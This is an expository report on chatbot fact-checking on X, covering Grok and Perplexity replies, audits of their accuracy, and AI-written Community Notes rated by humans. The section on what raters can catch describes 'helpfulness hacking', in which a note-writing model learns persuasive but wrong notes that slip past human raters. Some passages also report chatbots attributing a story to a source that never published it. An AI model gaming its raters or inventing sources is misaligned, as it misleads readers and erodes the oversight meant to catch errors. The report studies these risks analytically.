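On X, a user who doubts a post can reply to it and tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posts an answer underneath. A bot from the AI search company Perplexity works the same way. Most experiments in earlier sections tested displays and claims that researchers had chosen, whereas in a thread the user picks the claim, the bot picks the evidence, and strangers can read the answer.

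### What the reply contains

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts in public threads, made in January and February 2026. They searched for phrases such as "is this true" and took a random tenth of the matches. Half of Grok's replies came within 59 seconds. A reply gives the verdict and explanation in one short passage with no certainty score, so only the wording can convey doubt.

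Grok usually gave a firm verdict, rating 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false. It gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. The share of firm verdicts may be higher, because the AI model that sorted the answers labeled more of them mixed than two human coders did.

*Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In 2025 the leading chatbots answered every prompt, whereas a year earlier they had declined some, and they repeated false claims about twice as often as before. NewsGuard found them especially prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news, when a checker has the most reason to give no verdict.

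Grok's replies also give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. Kim and colleagues found that links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though few people opened them. Most of Grok's replies have no link, but a phrase like "reports confirm" may still make an answer sound researched.

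Grok's replies differ most from other fact-checks in how often they confirm a post. Of the posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Professional fact-checkers choose their own claims and mostly choose false ones. In a dataset from 39 organisations, 8% of the verdicts were "true". X does not display Community Notes in which contributors judge a post accurate, though contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in this sample.

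Confirming a true post can be as useful as debunking a false one. In the headline experiment described earlier, nearly all the benefit of human fact-checks came from people believing true headlines more. But when a chatbot wrongly confirms a false post in a thread, the error is harmful because it removes the doubt that made the person ask.

### Many requests, small audiences

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. A later version of the paper, from September 2026, reports 1,555,275 requests.

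Some users tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post rather than to get an answer. In Wack and Warren's sample, an AI model classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these requests hardly changed the results.

The chatbots' replies are public, but few people see them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, the first months in which users could tag it. The median reply had 44 impressions (times it appeared on a screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the requests were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers rarely look. A typical answer therefore mainly serves the user who asked for it, whereas a label on the post would also reach the post's other readers.

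The check also comes late. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond in that period, but people who wanted something verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared. A bot that replies only when asked can't warn people who saw the post before the request, however quickly it responds.

Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and conclude that adoption was wide but shallow. The true share is probably lower, because they drew a sample of exchanges, and someone who had asked ten times could easily appear in it once. The sample must have been small, since Grok published around 450,000 posts in four days that June, according to data that DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, collected for a study discussed below. Bobek and colleagues add that many people may have been trying out a new feature.

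### How often the bots agree with each other and with people

*@Grok Is This True?* compared the two bots' ratings of posts that both had rated. It also compared each bot with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Whose ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

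In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated a post true and the other rated it false. In about another third, they differed less sharply, presumably because at least one gave an answer somewhere in between.

These figures make the bots look worse than they are, because professionals agree with one another only 64% of the time and no checker could be expected to agree with all of them much more often than that. A bot that matches them 54.5% of the time reaches about 85% of the human rate. A mismatch also doesn't always mean that the bot misled anyone, since "partly true" and "true" can describe the same post.

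Agreement rates depend heavily on how strictly verdicts are compared. Wack and Warren used one of Perplexity's search models to judge 600 records from their own sample. Where the model could reach a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Setting aside partial disagreements in the earlier study gives a similar rate of about 79% (52.6 divided by the sum of 52.6 and 13.6).

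The gap between Grok and professional fact-checkers may also have closed. In the February 2026 version of the paper, both bots agreed with fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The September version, as Wack and Warren report it, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Agreement was 57.9% for the model Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Part of the change could be due to which Grok was measured, since the February version had already found that the Grok models available to software developers did about as well as humans, while the bot on X did worse. Users in threads may therefore have been getting a weaker checker than the company could provide.

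When Wack and Warren treated Perplexity's judgements as correct, the share of true posts fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%, even though Grok and Perplexity disagreed on roughly one firm verdict in five or six. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so Grok can give a decent estimate of how much of what people doubt is true and still be wrong about the post a particular person asked about.

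### What readers do when they see the bot's name

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, reports that seeing the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs meaningfully more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. X always shows the bot's name above its reply, so the result with Grok named is the one that applies to real threads.

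People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people have in other research.

The person who asks a chatbot to check a post may therefore take its answer quite differently from the people who read along. Unlike the post's author or a reader from the other party, the person asking chose the bot, and may be more willing than the average participant to accept what it writes. If the other readers' reactions depend on the bot's name, some of the people who need a correct verdict will find it less persuasive than its evidence warrants.

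### One fake video and 312 answers

Even a single bot can contradict itself when checking a new claim. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines an AI-generated video from June 2025 that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport destroyed and had over 6.8 million views. The poster insisted it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

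Some of Grok's answers called the video fabricated and others confirmed the damage, sometimes within the same minute. In some replies, Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran and cited text that wasn't in the video, where the only words were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Including answers that named another airport, 34% treated the damage as real.

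None of this was visible to someone who asked once. They received one reply, in the same assured style whether it was right or wrong, and could discover the disagreement only by finding the answers to other people. Suppose that each answer independently had a 34% chance of treating the damage as real. Two answers would then disagree with probability

2 · 0.34 · 0.66 ≈ 0.45

Asking twice would have exposed the problem a little under half the time. The rest includes the cases (about 12%) in which both answers were wrong, and a user would probably think the second confirmed the first.

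Developers can estimate a chatbot's uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly, and users already do this when many of them ask Grok about a viral post. X could combine the answers into one reply, or show a notice when they conflict. An outside tracker, described in Indicator's *who gets grokked the most*, lists the posts that draw the most English-language requests and gives the median of Grok's replies to each. Indicator, which reports on online deception, strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict, though it thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

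The replies' small reach also limits how much good the correct ones could do. Even if each of the 312 replies had ten times the median audience that Bobek and colleagues measured, together they would have had about 137,000 impressions, equal to 2% of the video's views.

Searching the news did not always help. Grok said that another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real, and cited reports of strikes from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. The reports were accurate, but they were not evidence that the video showed one of those strikes. A user who opened these reputable sources might well have felt reassured.

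Grok could also be consistent about a new claim. DFRLab found that in more than 170 answers about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, Grok always replied that it could not verify the claim. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but this one was appropriate.

### What the tests from 2026 measured

Grok and its competitors have changed a lot since June 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and another that assumed it had. Six chatbots with web access, including Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, answered all 30 questions.

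On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery in Kyiv, all six rejected the premise. Meta's software had labeled accurate posts about the same attack "false". Traditional search engines and the AI summaries at the top of search results more often left users with only the false story.

Under the fairly strict scoring, an answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI lost credit on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links,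 and that people rarely ask such questions. The first objection is partly fair for people who read the whole response, but less so for those who read only the opening lines on a phone.

Another limitation is that the test shows how well chatbots resist propaganda, but not how well they tell true posts from false ones. All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have earned a perfect score. In real threads, Grok rates about half of the doubted posts as true, and an overly suspicious checker would do badly there.

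Over five months, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on new viral claims that it was checking itself. It tested them before and after publishing its own articles and recorded 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok treated AI-generated videos of a cost-of-living protest and of Keir Starmer as real, and several models did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The failure that DFRLab documented in 2025 was still occurring in 2026.

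Such a list is better for identifying which claims cause trouble than for measuring how often chatbots fail. Full Fact tested the models through their developer interfaces, and the companies that responded disputed its method. For Grok, at least, using the developer interface may not have made the results look worse, since Renault and colleagues had found that the developer versions agreed more closely with human fact-checkers than the bot on X did.

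Pictures and videos also make up less of the demand than the examples suggest. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% were about whether a stated fact was true. The risk to users is therefore uneven, high for dramatic war footage and probably much lower for an ordinary statistic.

Chatbots also make mistakes on ordinary facts. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency and balance on civic matters. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, and some applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom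 to all four nations. In a handful of cases, an answer changed from one day to the next without good reason, which a test that asked each question only once would have missed.

Averaging these results into one error rate would be misleading because the tests used different kinds of claims. The propaganda test used only false stories, Full Fact's August analysis used claims that had already caught a fact-checker's attention, and its daily questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics. The testers also questioned the chatbots directly, where answers can be longer than replies in a thread. The kind of claim matters to a user of X because the bots do best when reliable pages about it already exist.

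### The human work behind the answers

That dependence on existing pages is clearest in a study of an easier case, where professionals had already checked every claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received, or answer that they had too little information.

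The researchers scored each label separately. Precision, P, is the share of the model's uses of a label that match PolitiFact's. Recall, R, is the share of PolitiFact's uses of that label that the model reproduces. The two combine into

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

and the average over the six labels is the macro F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. If a model is right in 40% of the cases where it answers "half true", but finds only 20% of the claims that PolitiFact rated half true, the F1 for that label is about 0.27. Confusing "true" with "mostly true" counts as fully wrong, so a low score can include many near misses.

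Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 when answering from memory. Having a model reason at length before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's unaided score of 0.27, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and almost never cited a page. When the researchers instead supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

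DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by a lack of the right information rather than by their reasoning. The experiment supports this less broadly than it may seem to. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries given to a model included the one about the claim in question 98% of the time. The model could therefore score well just by recognising the right summary and copying its verdict. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the answer.

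The high scores show that a chatbot can provide a useful service by delivering an existing fact-check to someone who asks, but not that it could have done the check itself. The researchers acknowledge that results on breaking news could be worse. The models they used are now old, and current ones would probably score higher without the summaries.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews a year of Grok's replies on X that mentioned the fact-checking site Factnameh, many of them about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but at other times it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. During the 2025 war, Grok also cited the Community Note under the fake airport video. It began doing so within about a minute of the earliest sign of the note, and cited it 67 times in rejecting the video. Grok's accuracy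 improved after the note appeared, although some later answers still called the footage real.

If Grok relies on notes that people write, it matters whether Grok makes them less willing to write any. In a working paper summarised by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch in threads to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suggest that chatbots may be replacing Community Notes more than complementing them, but don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the fall.

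After allowing for factors such as the topic and the number of replies, Bobek and colleagues found that posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a request for a Community Note or a note rated helpful. They infer that the two systems run largely in parallel.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Users had asked Grok at least once about every post in Bobek and colleagues' data, so the researchers could not compare these posts with ones nobody had asked about. If contributors stopped writing notes because Grok now seemed to do the job, the number of notes would fall across the whole platform, and comparing these posts with one another would not reveal it. Zhou and Hou's method can detect a general fall but provides only weak evidence of its cause. It projects from three months of data and assumes that nothing else changed, but those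 months included the start of a new American presidency, when there may have been more than usual to annotate.

Later data don't suggest that notes have disappeared from the posts people doubt. In spring 2025, about 10% of the posts that users asked Grok to verify had any note, and 2.2% had one that readers could see. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, the figures were 15.6% and 3.3%. The samples differ in language and types of post, so the higher figures aren't reliable evidence of growth. They also don't show that human contributors came back, because Indicator reports that AI note writers, which X let into the programme in September 2025, have partly hidden its gradual decline.

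When a note appears, it usually comes after the chatbot's answer. In the 2026 sample, 968 of the questioned posts displayed a note, but only 55 did so before the first person asked Grok. The median note became visible 7.3 hours after that question. People who ask early therefore usually get an answer that can't draw on the note, and that is when a wrong answer is most likely.

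## AI-written notes that people rate before they are shown

In Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, volunteers rate AI-written notes alongside human ones. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Grok, by contrast, posts its replies in threads without anyone checking them first.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. AI can therefore help produce notes faster and in greater numbers, they argue, as long as only humans rate them. X's announcement, quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), included the phrase "Humans still in charge." This design relies on raters to catch an AI writer's mistakes, including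 persuasive ones.

### From a doubted post to a displayed note

The process starts when users who doubt a post press a button to request a note, or show their doubt indirectly, for instance by asking Grok whether the post is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X sorts these posts into four feeds by the strength of the demand. In June 2026, the smallest feed, limited to posts with requests from several users, contained about 430 posts a day. The largest, for which one indirect signal is enough, contained about 24,400.

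An AI writer is a program that reads one or more of these feeds, researches a post and drafts a note. Anyone can build one. According to X's developer guide, a note can have at most 280 characters and must include a link to a source. Contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "cites good sources".

Software combines the ratings and gives each note one of three statuses. If a note is "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH), X displays it under the post. A note is "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH) if contributors have rejected it, and "Needs More Ratings" (NMR) if they have not reached a consensus, often because too few have rated it. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings before X will display it.

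### Why one side's support is not enough

The software that sets the status is a bridging algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe in detail. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that a person u gives to a note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two match. The last term, iₙ, is the part of the note's appeal that the other terms cannot account for, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

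The software infers each rater's viewpoint as a number from their past ratings, without data on their politics. In practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning ones.

To find the values, the software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

0.15 · (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 · (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The software penalizes the helpfulness score five times more heavily than the viewpoint factors, so it attributes a rating to viewpoint whenever it can. In the 2022 version, X displayed notes that scored at least 0.40 and rejected those at or below −0.08. X has since added more scoring stages.

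To illustrate the effect, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

| Ratings the note receives | Share "helpful" | Note's viewpoint factor fₙ | Helpfulness score iₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right-leaning "helpful", 2 left-leaning "not helpful" | 80% | about 0.5 | about 0 | No |
| 10 right-leaning "helpful", no left-leaning raters | 100% | about 0.42 | about 0.08 | No |
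| 5 right-leaning and 5 left-leaning, all "helpful" | 100% | about 0 | nearly 0.5 | Yes |

In the top row, a viewpoint factor of 0.5 predicts every rating correctly (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the right-leaning raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the others), so the helpfulness score has nothing left to explain. In the middle row, either term could explain the enthusiasm, but the penalty is smallest when five-sixths of it is assigned to viewpoint. Viewpoint can't explain the ratings in the bottom row, because any slant that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other.

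In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note chosen this way were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. They call such notes "informative", but the survey measured whether people came to doubt posts that contributors had already called misleading. A convincing note that was wrong could have had the same effect.

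### Entry tests and daily quotas for AI writers

Miller and colleagues are the main source on how X manages AI writers, and they have a stake in it. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, where they run both the programme and its largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Outsiders can check some of their results because X publishes the notes and ratings, and the team has released the writer's code.

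A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of its work:

- At least 95% of the notes must contain links that open.
- A classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
- A model that predicts whether contributors will think a note addresses the claim without giving an opinion must score enough of them well. At least 30% have to beat the weakest fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

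None of these is a test of whether the note is true. For example, a link can open without supporting the note. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process, and 32 of them had submitted notes for rating.

After that, the number of notes a writer can submit depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (CRH − CRNH) / (CRH + CRNH + NMR)

Suppose X displays 18 of a writer's last 100 notes, contributors reject 4, and the other 78 still need more ratings. The hit rate is (18 − 4) / 100, or 14%. For hit rates from 10% to 15%, the daily quota is 50 + 3,000 · (hit rate − 0.10), so this writer gets 170 notes a day. If X also displayed five of the undecided notes, the hit rate would be 19% and the quota would be 440, because the quota rises faster above 15%. It reaches its maximum of 500 notes a day at a hit rate of 20%.

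Human writers would have a low hit rate under this rule. Of their notes that have at least ten ratings or a decision, 10.4% are displayed and 9.0% are rejected, and the difference, 1.4%, is their hit rate. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day. Recent rejections can also lower an AI writer's limit. It falls to five notes a day if contributors have rejected three of the writer's last five decided notes, and to two a day if they have rejected eight of the last ten.

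The quotas keep careless bots from flooding the system. They also give every operator a strong reason to write notes that contributors will accept, which encourages accuracy only to the extent that contributors can recognise it.

### Who writes the notes now

The Community Writer raises its hit rate in several ways. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and several filters discard weak drafts. One filter helps with accuracy by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so a note claiming that a video is old must link to a page showing the same video. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and can withdraw a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

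Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings. Its displayed notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes. Speed helped, as the Community Writer's note was first on 60% of the posts where another writer had also proposed one, not counting notes it later deleted.

The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) put AI's share of the notes visible each day at 5 to 10% in autumn 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

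Many of these notes are on posts that would otherwise have had none. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had only AI notes, and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI notes and felt no need to write alternatives. It is equally possible that some contributors missed those posts, or stopped writing because Grok or the bots seemed to be doing the job. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street Institute of data from September 2025 to March 2026, gives some support to Miller and colleagues' inference. It found that human contributors kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

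The figures also make it harder to describe the notes as the work of a community. X tells users on its help page that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. Contributors still choose which notes X displays, but a program run by the Community Notes team now drafts more than half of those notes.

### A field test against human writers

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker had both co-written the 2025 proposal with X's staff, but they built and ran their own AI note writer. It used one of xAI's Grok models to search the web and X, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for 6.9% because of a lack of evidence.

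From November 2025 to January 2026, the AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes more "helpful" ratings and fewer "not helpful" ones than the human notes.

However, the advantage varied with raters' politics and the topic of the post. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between individual raters and notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The advantage was largest for posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. There was little or no advantage for posts about AI-generated content, which Grok has also struggled with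 in threads.

Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings (the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes), and a penalty in the scoring formula keeps a note's score close to zero until it has enough ratings. About half of the posts with an AI note had no human note, and those posts may have attracted less attention.

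To reduce the problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Slightly more AI notes would have qualified for display (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied in 71% of comparisons, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

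Even this comparison has two weaknesses. A contributor who reads two notes may judge the second by what they learned from the first. Contributors could also see which notes came from AI, so their ratings partly reflect what they think of AI.

R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates, 18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human ones. But it compared all notes on all posts. Human contributors write about many things that AI writers rarely touch, such as cryptocurrency spam, and 17.6% of their notes said that the post was not misleading. X does not display such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate only to about 10.8%, so most of the gap must have other causes, probably including the choice of posts. Li and Bakker's ratings are better evidence about the notes themselves, and they suggest a modest advantage for AI.

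### What raters can and can't catch

All of these results measure helpfulness, and the argument for human rating needs more than that. It needs contributors to treat accurate and inaccurate notes differently. Let w be the share of proposed notes that are wrong, d₁ the share of accurate notes that X displays, and d₀ the share of wrong ones. The share of displayed notes that are wrong is then

w·d₀ / [w·d₀ + (1 − w)·d₁]

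Suppose 10% of a writer's proposed notes are wrong. If X displays 18% of the accurate notes and 3% of the wrong ones, about 2% of the displayed notes are wrong. If the wrong notes are so persuasive that X displays 18% of them too, 10% of the displayed notes are wrong. The writer's overall display rate would be 16.5% in the first case and 18% in the second, so the writer would look slightly better on display rate when its wrong notes fooled the raters.

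Li and colleagues foresaw this problem in their proposal and called it "helpfulness hacking". A model that learns to maximise helpfulness scores could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and gather apparent support for them. The Community Writer's main drafting model has since been trained in roughly this way, on data about what people previously found helpful. The risk therefore applies to the system as X now runs it, although this doesn't show that the model misleads anyone.

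The bridging algorithm protects well against partisan errors. If a note wrongly criticises a Democrat, left-leaning raters have a motive to find the mistake, and without their support the note's score stays low. The algorithm protects much less against errors that neither side has any reason to notice, such as a wrong date or a misread statistic. If both sides find such a note clear and fair, the algorithm treats their agreement as a sign of quality.

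The reasons contributors gave suggest that they preferred AI notes mainly for their tone and sources, which can be good even when a note is wrong. In Li and Bakker's data, raters were more likely to say that AI notes cited good sources (58.2%, against 51.2% for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. Among raters who had some criticism, about as many called the AI notes incorrect (24.0%) as the human ones (22.6%). This doesn't indicate that AI notes are less accurate, because a smaller proportion of their ratings were critical.

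Ratings of a note's sources are also hard to interpret. A contributor who ticks "cites good sources" may have read the page or may only have recognised the name Reuters. That name appeared in 7.7% of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 1.6% of the human ones. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, most people did not open the links. Contributors volunteer to check notes and may be more careful, but a rating records only their judgement and any reasons they tick.

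Contributors also have limited time to rate notes. R Street Institute guesses that a rating takes a minute and a half. If that is about right, contributors spend less time on a note than Si and colleagues' participants spent reading ten paragraphs of evidence for one claim. More than half of the notes that still needed ratings in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. The Community Writer eases this shortage by using ratings sparingly, partly by withdrawing weak notes early, but ratings are also the only human check on what it writes.

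Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the Community Notes model has allowed for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, so a careful rater has no more influence than a hasty one with the same viewpoint. The 2022 version dropped raters whose early judgements matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time, but that filter removes people who disagree with the consensus, including any who spotted an error that everyone else missed.

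In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Helpfulness scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, especially when they came from more active contributors. But X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

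Li and colleagues suggest giving raters more help, for example by having one AI attack a note and another defend it. Professional fact-checkers would prefer to add experts. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The fact-checkers saw that AI could write notes faster and in greater numbers, but they worried about invented sources and fluent, misleading text. Many thought AI should assist and not publish without human oversight. The researchers propose a system in which contributors handle simple claims and pass complex or high-stakes ones to professionals.

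### How accurate the displayed notes are

There is little direct evidence on how accurate the notes are. The most reassuring figure comes from a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study predates AI note writers and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, so it is weak evidence for the accuracy of AI notes on breaking news. Miller and colleagues, Li and Bakker, and the R Street Institute all judged AI notes by contributors' reactions rather than by checking them against the facts.

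The closest thing to direct evidence is CJR's report, which found many AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. One placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called Trump a private citizen while he was president. Contributors kept both from public view, but anyone who follows the news could have spotted these errors without opening a source.

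A more plausible error concerned a clip from the American news channel MSNBC of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston in October 2025. An AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that the video was from 2017. X never displayed the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

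The case shows that a proposed note can do harm even if X never officially shows it to the public. It is weaker evidence that raters recognised the mistake, because the note began to spread before they had finished rating it. X displays only a minority of notes, accurate or not, so many wrong notes will stay hidden simply because nobody rated them.

In R Street Institute's data, contributors' most common complaint about AI notes was that the note wasn't needed. They gave this reason in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters can easily catch this kind of failure because they only need to read the post, so human judgement seems to work as intended here.

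### What readers are told

When X announced AI writers, Indicator reported that they would be clearly labelled. According to Miller and colleagues, purple text identifies a note as AI-generated on the form where contributors rate it and on the note's detail page. They mention no label on the note as it appears under a post, where most people read it. Ordinary readers therefore seem to learn that AI wrote a note only if they open its details, which few are likely to do for a note of 280 characters.

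Readers can weigh raters' approval of a note properly only if they know what it covers. Someone who sees a "community note" may well assume that a person investigated the claim, when contributors may only have found an AI's account of it clear, fair and well sourced. This matters even if, as Li and colleagues might argue, the raters' approval earns readers' trust regardless of who wrote the note.

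The label's position could also become a legal matter in the EU, because SpaceXAI itself runs the largest AI note writer and the disclosure rules described earlier probably apply to its notes on subjects of public interest.
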